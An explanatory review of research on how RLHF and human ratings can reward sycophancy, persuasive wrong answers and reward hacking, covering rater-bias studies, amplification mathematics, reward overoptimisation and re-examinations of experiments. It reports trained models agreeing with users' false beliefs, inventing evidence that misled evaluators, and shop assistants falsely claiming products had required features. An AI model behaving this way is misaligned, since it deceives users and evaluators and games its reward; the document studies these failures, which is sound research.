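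In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar and colleagues (2025) showed 300 lay readers answers to health questions. Doctors on an online platform had written some of the answers. A language model had written the others, which physicians had sorted into high and low accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice. The comparison mixes style with authorship, so it doesn't isolate any one feature of the writing, but it does show that readers' trust was a poor guide to which medical answers were sound.

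### Agreement with the user

An answer can also please by telling the reader that she is right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in a public dataset called HH-RLHF, in which crowd workers chose the more helpful of two responses for Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The researchers sampled 15,000 pairs. They had GPT-4 compare the responses on 23 features, such as how truthful each was, how empathetic, and how well it matched the user's beliefs. Then they estimated what each feature contributed to the workers' choices:

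P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)))

Here φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α is the weight for that feature inferred from the workers' choices. The largest effects raised a response's chance of being preferred from 50 to about 56 per cent, which corresponds to an α of about 0.24. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped, so an answer that agrees with the user but is less truthful gains on one feature and loses on another. In this part of the study, GPT-4 judged whether responses were correct, and nobody checked the facts.

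Sharma and colleagues ran a second experiment with answers whose correctness was better established. They collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each, prepared one reply that agreed with a user who believed it and another that explained why the user was mistaken. To make the agreeing replies convincing, they selected them from thousands of attempts. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. The workers usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions, which were those a language model had rated more likely to be true.

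The raters did fairly well, given how hard the researchers had worked to fool them. But the raters were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so they were not the ones being corrected.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta, which also trains models on human ratings, studied the question with more data. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they argue that earlier work often counted agreement as a fault even when the user was right. They used an AI grader to label the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched the majority verdict of human reviewers on about 92 per cent of 299 test cases.

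Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in HH-RLHF, Arena votes and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries. Most often, the two answers were equally agreeable. Excluding those ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and the Arena votes, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. The researchers conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement.

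An average over all votes includes many cases where the user was correct and a good answer should have agreed. Sycophancy matters when the user is wrong, and in those cases the results differ between datasets. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer's share of Arena votes exceeded the less agreeable one's by 23.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 points across all Arena votes. The corresponding gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favored the less agreeable answer.

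One possible reason is that Arena's voters ask their own questions, so the answers are agreeing with them, while the HH-RLHF workers only imagined that a request was theirs. Arena's pairs also usually come from two different models, and the more agreeable answer may have been better for some unrelated reason. In addition, an AI grader decides which moral claims are invalid, and a voter who backs the "wrong" answer may just disagree with the grader. The stakes for the user also had opposite effects in the two datasets. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the gap roughly doubled in the Arena votes but shrank by three-quarters in HH-RLHF.

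### Popular lecturers

Education researchers faced the same problem long before chatbots, because universities judge teachers partly by student ratings. For *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly introduced an actor as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. They had coached him to fill a lecture on game theory and medical education with double talk, invented words and contradictions, and to deliver it with warmth and humour. His 55 listeners, many of them professional educators, gave him mostly favourable ratings.

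The lecture can't prove that a charming speaker can pass off nonsense as learning, although it became famous as proof of this. No audience heard the same actor give a lecture with real content, so we can't tell how much content would have improved his ratings. Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original recording to new groups of students and again got favourable ratings. But when they asked the students directly about learning, the students didn't claim to have learned much. Their favourable ratings reflected their enjoyment of the performance, which most of the original questions were about.

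Better evidence comes from following students into later courses. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and gives everyone in a course the same exam. Professors whose students did well in the current course tended to receive higher ratings, but their students tended to do worse in the more advanced courses that followed. Some popular professors may have taught little beyond what the exam required.

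Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) found a similar gap in a physics course at Harvard. Students scored higher on a test after working through problems in class than after a polished lecture on the same material, but felt they had learned more from the lecture. They seem to have taken the effort of solving problems as a sign that they didn't understand the material.

Other studies have been more favorable to student ratings. In 1981, Cohen combined studies of courses with several parallel classes and found that students of better-rated teachers scored moderately higher on exams. Uttl, White and Gonzalez re-examined this literature in 2017 and concluded that most of the correlation came from small studies, with little or none in the larger ones.

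### Too little time, too little knowledge or a taste for style

A rater may prefer a wrong answer because she didn't have time to check it, because she didn't know enough to spot the mistake, or because she spotted it and liked the answer better anyway. Paying raters to take longer improves their ratings only in the first case.

Wu and Aji also had judges rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. If the crowd workers had noticed the major errors but liked the fuller answers anyway, they should have rated those answers lower for accuracy. But they rated short answers with several major errors 955 for accuracy, only slightly below the 963 they gave short correct answers. They mostly seem not to have noticed the errors.

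Lack of attention is a more likely reason than lack of knowledge in that case, since few adults need to look anything up to doubt a prescription of ten cups of coffee a day. The experts weren't doctors or historians, but they did much better with about two minutes on each comparison. Hosking's workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned the same 60 pence for each pair of responses whether or not they did.

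Raters are good at catching faults that anyone can see by reading. When Hosking and colleagues slipped in responses that belonged to a different request, the same workers rated them below the genuine ones more than 97 per cent of the time. But the workers also marked the misplaced responses as less *factual*, although attaching a true statement to the wrong question does not make it false. The researchers suspect that raters form an overall impression and let it influence their answers to specific questions. If so, a confident tone can make the facts seem sounder even to a rater who has no particular liking for that tone.

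Knowledge matters more as the material gets harder. Sharma's workers couldn't look anything up, and they did worst on the misconceptions that sounded most plausible. Patients and parents who read medical advice online are in a similar position. So are students, who have a whole term to judge a professor but can't yet know what the next course will demand. The Arena comparison by Chiang and colleagues can't separate the effect of time from that of knowledge, because the graduate students had more of both than ordinary voters. Paying for accuracy doesn't solve the problem by itself, since Wen and colleagues paid their raters for it and the raters still accepted many wrong answers.

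The best way to isolate raters' taste is to have them compare answers that are equally correct. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated why chatbots use words like "delve" and "intricate" so often. They compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after training on human preferences, and listed the words that the later version used more. They then prepared 30 pairs of scientific abstracts. Both abstracts in a pair covered the same material at the same length, but one contained many more of the listed words. The raters came mainly from African countries, because AI companies often recruit annotators in poorer countries where English is widely used.

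Raters chose the version with more of the listed words 52.4 per cent of the time. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but their test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, which they are not, because each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for this, but they reported that its estimate of 52.4 per cent differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is about one and a half standard errors above an even split, which is suggestive but short of the usual threshold of about two. They also discarded nearly half of their 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks.

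Raters chose the wordier style 54.5 per cent of the time when the text did not include "nuanced" and 46.6 per cent when it did, perhaps because they had learned to associate that word with chatbots. Juzek and Ward leave open whether raters like such words or use them as a quick sign of quality while skimming unfamiliar science. If raters use them as a quick sign, the preference would again reflect a lack of time or knowledge rather than taste.

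An experiment at Cambridge casts some doubt on whether raters can recognise their own preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 Prolific workers choose between pairs of AI responses. On four of each worker's 20 trials, the next page presented the rejected response as the worker's choice and asked the worker to explain why it was better. Workers failed to report the switch in 91 per cent of the 200 cases. One worker, who had chosen an answer linking Lucifer to the planet Venus, praised the substitute as "specific and accurate", although it stated that Lucifer is a planet.

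The 91 per cent shows how weakly workers held or remembered their choices, not whether those choices were wrong, because the switch came after they had chosen. The switch was also harder to notice because the page displayed only one response. In 34.5 per cent of the cases, the explanation fitted the response the worker had originally chosen, so some memory of it had survived. (Language models did the initial sorting of the explanations.) Wu also reports that the workers agreed with the choices already recorded for the same pairs only 56.1 per cent of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50. This figure bears more directly on ratings. Many of these pairs were probably close calls, where a small difference in length or tone could decide the choice.

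Raters' working conditions might also bias their judgments. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that people who annotate for long hours under stress, sometimes reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. They have not measured this effect. Most of the evidence they cite concerns content moderators, who screen disturbing material, and they say that direct evidence about people who rate AI responses is limited. They calculate that if strain affected 20 per cent of ratings and made a comforting answer 15 percentage points more likely to win each of them, the overall result would shift by 3 points. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not reduce that shift.

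## How training magnifies a small bias in ratings

Many of the biases that researchers have measured in ratings are modest. Wu and Aji's crowd, for example, preferred long answers with major errors to short correct ones by roughly 58 to 42. But a model trained on choices like these can end up giving the favoured kind of answer almost every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens. The paper is about agreement with a user's false belief, but most of its mathematics applies to any feature that raters like.

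### How training reweights a model's answers

Before training on ratings, a model already has some probability of giving each possible answer to a request. These are its base probabilities. RLHF tries to raise the reward model's score while keeping the new probabilities close to the base ones. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, taken over the answers the new model gives. A number called β sets the balance, and a larger β puts more weight on the score. The best possible compromise has a simple form:

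new probability = base probability × e^(βr) / Z

Here *r* is the answer's score and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70 per cent of the time and gives a wrong but pleasing answer the other 30 per cent. Raters who compare the two prefer the wrong one 60 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the wrong answer's score is then higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.405. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by 1.5. Those odds start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. At β = 5 they are 7.6 times as high, or 3.25, so the model gives the wrong answer 76 per cent of the time.

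| β | Share of wrong answers if raters prefer the wrong one 60% of the time | Share of wrong answers if raters prefer the correct one 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | under 1% |

The raters in the last column choose the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, yet training on their choices almost eliminates that answer. Imperfect raters can therefore still train a model towards the truth. The result depends on which answer they choose more often when the pleasing one and the correct one conflict.

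If raters lean towards wrong answers, a blind comparison of the old and new models won't reveal the loss of accuracy. Suppose the same raters compare the original model with the one trained at β = 10, and split evenly when both answers are correct or both are wrong. They would prefer the new model about 57 per cent of the time, even though the share of correct answers has fallen from 70 to 4 per cent.

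Careless raters slow this process but don't change its direction. If half the raters choose at random, the preference for the wrong answer shrinks from 60 to 55 per cent and the gap in scores falls to about 0.20. Reaching the same 76 per cent share then takes training at β = 10 instead of β = 5.

### Which answers gain

Real requests have many possible answers with many different scores, so Shapira and colleagues prove a general result. Let *g* be 1 if an answer has some feature, such as agreeing with the user, and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

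change in the share of answers with the feature = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the base model's answers. It is positive when answers with the feature tend to have larger values of e^(βr). In the two-answer example at β = 1, e^(βr) is 1.5 for the wrong answer and 1 for the correct one, so Z is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.105. Dividing this by Z gives 0.091, the rise from 30 to 39 per cent.

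The factor 0.3 × 0.7 would be much smaller if the base model hardly ever gave the pleasing answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its knowledge is not affected. That protection weakens as training gets stronger. With the same rater bias, a wrong answer that the base model gives 1 per cent of the time rises to only 7 per cent at β = 5 but 37 per cent at β = 10.

The reward model gets its bias from mixed pairs, in which raters compare an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user. Comparisons between two agreeing answers give no information about whether raters prefer agreement to correction. Shapira and colleagues calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each mixed pair, then average them. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting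 answers. When the gap is positive, light training makes the language model agree more often with false beliefs. If the fit is imperfect, the gap is still positive as long as the average is positive and large enough compared with the error.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons against corrections and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose nine-tenths of them beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, while the remaining tenth are so grovelling that they win only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but the log-odds average 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595), or about −0.09, because the grovelling answers lose so heavily. Very light training would therefore reduce agreement slightly.

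Harder training on the same scores would increase the share of agreeing answers. At β = 1, the grovelling answers have almost disappeared, but the other agreeing answers have become more common, and agreeing answers as a whole have risen from 30 per cent to about 37 per cent. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite reversal, in which agreeing answers score better on average but a few exceptional corrections dominate once β is large. A developer who checks only the average scores could therefore wrongly predict whether heavy training will make a model agree more or less.

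In experiments, Sharma's crowd workers usually favoured the truthful correction, while Wu and Aji's raters favoured a longer answer that contained errors. Because results differ, each developer has to measure how often its own raters, on its own questions, choose the correct answer over a more pleasing one.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without retraining anything. The model writes N answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. For this best-of-N method, Shapira and colleagues prove a parallel formula:

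change in the share of answers with the feature = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, so it is 0.5 for the median answer and 1 for the best. With N = 4, the median answer has a weight of 0.5³, or 0.125, compared with 1 for the best. As N grows, the weight concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, much as it does when β grows.

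In the two-answer example, the reward model picks a wrong answer whenever at least one of the N samples is wrong. The probability of this is 1 − 0.7^N, which is 51 per cent for two samples, 76 per cent for four and 97 per cent for ten. If the correct answer scored higher, the reward model would pick a wrong answer from four samples less than 1 per cent of the time.

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. If the reward model learned raters' preferences perfectly, a 51 to 49 preference for pleasing answers over correct ones would do as much harm as a 60 to 40 preference. In practice, the scores of the two kinds of answer overlap, so the effect builds more slowly.

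### Tests on existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues derive these results for an idealised process, with unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them as well as its formula allows, and training that finds the exact optimum. The best-of-N formula doesn't need the last assumption, because that method involves no further training. In practice, reward models learn from limited data and training stops short of the optimum. The researchers acknowledge that either could change the predicted effect.

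They therefore checked whether public reward models favour agreement with false beliefs. Their questions came from SycophancyEval, a test set from Sharma's group that adds a user's opinion to factual questions. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they told a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that were accurate. Three reward models trained on human preferences then scored the answers.

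The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. This proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" The answers that corrected the user scored higher on most prompts, so accuracy had a considerable effect on the scores.

The researchers then split the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different language model. As N grew, that model agreed with users more often on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

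The 30 to 40 per cent figure is uncertain for several reasons. The reward models had between about 0.4 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and commercial ones are often much larger. The instructions to agree or correct may also have changed the tone of the answers, so some of the gap could come from a preference for encouraging or confident prose. One of the paper's sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that doesn't seem to endorse any harmful error.

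Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that feedback from people rating answers to their own questions produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters. Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind to a mistaken user, or because they hold the mistaken belief themselves. The second reason should matter most when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, since an independent rater will often not share the asker's misconception.

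They did not test this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a contrast between Arena's voters and hired annotators that is consistent with it but does not prove it. A proper test would have the people who asked the questions and independent annotators rate the same pairs of answers, then train a separate model on each group's choices.

### Selecting for persuasiveness when it varies more

In the two-answer example, an answer can be pleasing or correct but not both. The next example, which is hypothetical, removes that conflict. Suppose raters score each candidate by adding its competence to its persuasiveness. The two qualities are independent and both follow a bell curve, but persuasiveness has four times the variance of competence. The candidates could be answers, or private versions of a model from which a company publishes the best-rated one.

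Give competence a variance of 1 and persuasiveness a variance of 4, so that ratings have a variance of 5. The expected gain in competence from choosing a highly rated candidate is then:

gain in competence = gain in rating × 1 / (1 + 4)

A candidate rated 5 points above average is, on average, 1 point more competent and 4 points more persuasive, even though the raters gave both equal weight. Choosing the highest-rated of 100 candidates raises the rating by about 5.6 points and competence by about 1.1. Choosing on competence alone would have raised competence by 2.5.

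Competence still improves here, and it keeps improving as the company selects harder. With these variances, it would fall only if the correlation between persuasiveness and competence were below −0.5, meaning that persuasive candidates tended to be less competent. So strong selection on ratings doesn't by itself make systems worse, even when most of the variation in ratings comes from persuasiveness.

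Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail once people optimise it.

- **Regressional:** the measure combines the goal with something else, and selection raises both. The competence example is of this kind. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the case of choosing basketball players by height alone, and notes that this is the easiest kind to deal with, because a statistician can discount the measure in advance.
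- **Extremal:** the measure follows the goal over the usual range and stops doing so beyond it. Longer answers may be better up to a page, and training may then produce ten pages.
- **Causal:** the measure and the goal share a cause, so changing the measure directly leaves the goal where it was. If informative answers happen to be long, padding a short one won't make it informative.
- **Adversarial:** the system being measured actively manipulates the measure.

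*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional kind is just the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure, whereas Goodhart's law suggests something going unexpectedly wrong. The two-answer example doesn't fit any of the four kinds neatly. In it, the ratings favoured the wrong answer before training, and training only made the model follow them more closely.

The reassuring result about competence also depends on assuming bell curves. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure equal to the goal plus an error, and finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. But if enormous errors are common enough, and more common than enormous values of the goal, the highest-scoring candidates are mostly those with huge errors, and among them higher scores go with lower values of the goal. If the goal has more extreme values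 than the error, optimisation remains useful, a case that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls benign. For ratings, it therefore matters whether a few candidates are vastly more persuasive than the rest, which an average over ordinary answers wouldn't reveal.

### Over-optimised reward models

The reward model also makes mistakes of its own in reproducing the raters' preferences, and training can exploit those too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results against the gold model.

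The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. For best-of-N, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = a/(2b), then declines. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results for up to 1,000 samples per request, then found that it also held for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log *d* replacing *d* inside the brackets.

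Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold scores that training could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than guessing. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold scores mainly to extremal failure, in which training produces answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. Regressional failure can't explain the decline, because under the bell-curve assumptions it would slow the rise in the gold score but not reverse it.

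The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It also reports that retraining reward models on fresh feedback slows the decline, but by less each time. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal-reasoning model on a reward for surface features of its answers. That reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a separate measure of true reward stayed near zero.

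In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the gain achievable through training grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the original model. The smaller term sets the limit, so moving further from the original model doesn't help once log M is the smaller term. In that case, in the simplest reading of the formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent.

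Aouad and colleagues also used a model as the gold judge, this time one with 70 billion parameters. In both studies the gold model's ratings count as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, since human labellers sometimes choose an option that only appears to match what they want. They give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

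A developer therefore has to deal with two gaps, one between the reward model and the raters and one between the raters and the truth. Collecting more comparisons narrows the first, and stopping training early limits the damage from the reward model's remaining mistakes. More comparisons don't narrow the second, and stopping early helps with it only by keeping the trained model closer to where it started, which also gives up improvements the ratings would have produced elsewhere.

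### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to remove the raters' lean from the reward itself. When a user's belief is false, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any answer that endorses it:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among the base model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among its correcting answers. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, the penalty λ is zero. In the two-answer example, λ is 0.405 at every β, which exactly cancels the raters' preference and leaves the share of wrong answers at 30 per cent. The policy trained with this penalty is the closest to the result of ordinary training among all policies that make the model no more sycophantic than it was before training.

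The penalty stops sycophancy from growing but isn't meant to reduce existing sycophancy. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false. That is feasible for the belief about muscle and fat, but harder for open-ended advice, where developers rely on ratings most. A single penalty averaged over many prompts would take less work than one for each prompt. Shapira and colleagues cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether their own version preserves the other benefits of training on ratings.

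Someone also has to build an automatic detector of agreement for use during training. A model can endorse a belief without saying so, for example by mentioning only the facts that support it. If the detector misses this, training will favour answers that agree in that way.

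## Whether models trained on approval become more convincing without becoming more correct

The covariance result of Shapira and colleagues implies that training on ratings can raise approval while lowering correctness if the answers raters like best tend to be wrong. Testing whether this happens in practice requires measuring both approval and correctness before and after training. Wen and colleagues did this in a study with human evaluators and found that approval rose while correctness did not change. A later examination of their code has changed which conclusions those results can support.

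### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues trained small models of 7 billion parameters on two tasks. A question-answering model, based on Meta's Llama 2, had to choose between the correct answer to a question about a long passage and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. They trained it in separate runs with a "general" reward model built from Arena votes and a "task-specific" one built from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. They rewarded a programming model, based on DeepSeek-Coder, for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

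The researchers hired 45 people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to judge the answers about passages, and 20 people to judge the programs. They dismissed ten people from each group for reasons such as poor accuracy, carelessness or cheating. Most of the 35 who remained to judge the answers were teachers, writers, editors or students, and each had three minutes per answer with the passage at hand. The ten who remained to judge the programs were students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. The evaluators covered 250 questions per task and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

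| Set-up | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. After the task-specific training, evaluators misjudged 58.5 per cent of the outputs, so they would have done better by tossing a coin. (The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which keeps the comparison fair.)

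If correctness didn't change, we can work out how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. Approval is the share of outputs that are wrong and accepted plus the share that are right and accepted. The evaluators' error rate is the share that are wrong and accepted plus the share that are right and rejected. The rise in wrong outputs that evaluators accepted is therefore half the sum of the rises in approval and in the error rate. For programming, this is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14.4 points, which accounts for the whole rise in approval. With the general reward model, it is 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the task-specific one, it is 10.8 points, more than the total rise of 6.0, because evaluators also accepted fewer right answers.

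Lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' higher error rates. They used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71 per cent of evaluators in the task-specific set-up, 76 per cent in the general one and 90 per cent in programming, so the higher averages weren't due to a few gullible people.

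After training, the model's wrong answers were harder to detect. Before training, its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and evaluators noticed. Afterwards, its arguments defended one answer throughout and used more convincing evidence, some of it invented. In one case about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running a few tests of their own. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but it was clearly laid out and its error was easy to find.

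Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, using the answer key and the full set of program tests as the reward. Correctness then rose, approval rose only a little or fell, and the false positive rate grew much less than it did in models trained on the ordinary reward. They concluded that flaws in the ordinary reward had led the other models to learn to exploit human weaknesses.

### What the code showed

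Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this work, but when they reran the question-answering training, the model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98 per cent of the time. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens during reinforcement learning, roughly a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but this limit was less than an eighth of that. When they used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still held enough information to answer the questions, it classified the large majority as insufficient.

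The reward models couldn't check the answers either. In the appendix to the original paper, Wen and colleagues list the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, the two options, the chosen answer and the argument, but not the passage. The general reward model also didn't receive the passage during this training. Since the model being trained usually had no way to determine the correct answer, the argument was about the only thing training could improve.

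Fluri, Chandna and Carroll then fixed the general set-up by giving both models the full passage, switching to a language model that could read texts of that length, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49 per cent before training to 72 per cent after. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing between two options.

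In their next run, they kept the new model and the reasoning step but again cut the passages and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy ended well below that of the repaired run, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the lost accuracy, but it can't alone explain why accuracy originally fell as the reward rose. The older model or the lack of a reasoning step must also have contributed, but they did not test those two changes separately.

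They didn't repeat the whole study, partly because of the cost. Each repaired run needed eight powerful graphics processors for about three days. They had no human evaluators, so they have no new figures for approval or false positives. They also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, although the same objection applies to it, and they didn't repeat the programming training. They found that about 30 per cent of the programming problem descriptions exceeded the length limit, a milder version of the same fault, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

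The original researchers reply that cutting long texts is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to avoid it. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. This second point has some merit, because a reward model without the passage resembles a rater who hasn't read it. But their own evaluators had the passage, and the paper presented its methods as standard practice without discussing either restriction. It is also hard to see why a developer would train a model to answer questions about text it can't see. The experiment that trained on correctness doesn't settle the matter, because it replaced the reward model with the answer key.

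Evaluators who were paid for accuracy accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained, and the re-examination does not challenge those measurements. But the claim that ordinary training produces this effect no longer holds, at least for the questions about passages. The argument for expecting persuasion depended on looking right being easier than being right, which was true in the original set-up because the model could not read the passage. Once it could, answering correctly became the easier way to earn a higher reward, and the model learned to do that.

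The programming result is more reliable, because its known fault is smaller and its explanation is straightforward. Training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, which were the kind evaluators ran. But the result comes from ten evaluators, the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the reward was a hand-made imitation of ratings.

### Simulated customers and users

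In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) set up a virtual shop where a customer looked for a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or none. The assistant could see a table of the products' features, but the customer couldn't. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and judged which of two assistants had served it better. The researchers call the training RLHF, but no human gave ratings during it.

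The study compared the simulated customer's satisfaction with the value of the purchase. Buying nothing scored 0, and a product without the required feature scored −1. A product with the feature scored the lowest available price for that feature divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1. As training continued, satisfaction rose but the average value of the purchases fell below zero, meaning that customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. When the customer learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the service, training raised the value of the purchases. This suggests that the timing of the rating caused the decline.

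*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what these trained assistants said. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. The researchers varied what the assistant's table recorded about the cheapest product. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the share of replies claiming it had the feature rose from 11.8 per cent before training to 67.9 per cent after. When the table didn't specify, the share rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent.

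They also wanted to know whether the assistant had lost track of the truth or had stopped reporting it. To estimate its "internal belief", they put the same matter to the model as a multiple-choice question and read off the probability it gave to the statement being true. Their Bullshit Index compares this probability with what the assistant told the customer:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here *r* is the correlation between the probability and the claim, which is counted as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". If the assistant makes a claim only when the probability is high, *r* is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. An assistant that consistently claimed the opposite would also score near 0, because *r* would be close to −1 and its claims would still depend on the facts. An index near 1 means the claims have little to do with the probability. The index rose by about 0.29 after training, and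 the researchers concluded that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

Other figures in the paper are weaker evidence. OpenAI's language model o3-mini judged how often the assistants used empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. In the shop, paltering rose by 57.8 percentage points and unverified claims by 55.6. On the researchers' broader set of 2,400 scenarios, each of the four kinds rose by only 8 to 10 points. Human participants barely agreed about what belonged in these categories (they scored between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). o3-mini matched the majority of them 70 to 90 per cent of the time, but a majority verdict means less when individuals differ this much. The claims about product features are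 better evidence because the researchers could check them against a table.

These experiments answer the main objection to the question-answering study, because the assistant was able to tell the truth but stopped doing so. They don't show that people would have rewarded the assistant for being untruthful. A real customer might ask for a specification sheet, or remember that the last television they bought wasn't as described.

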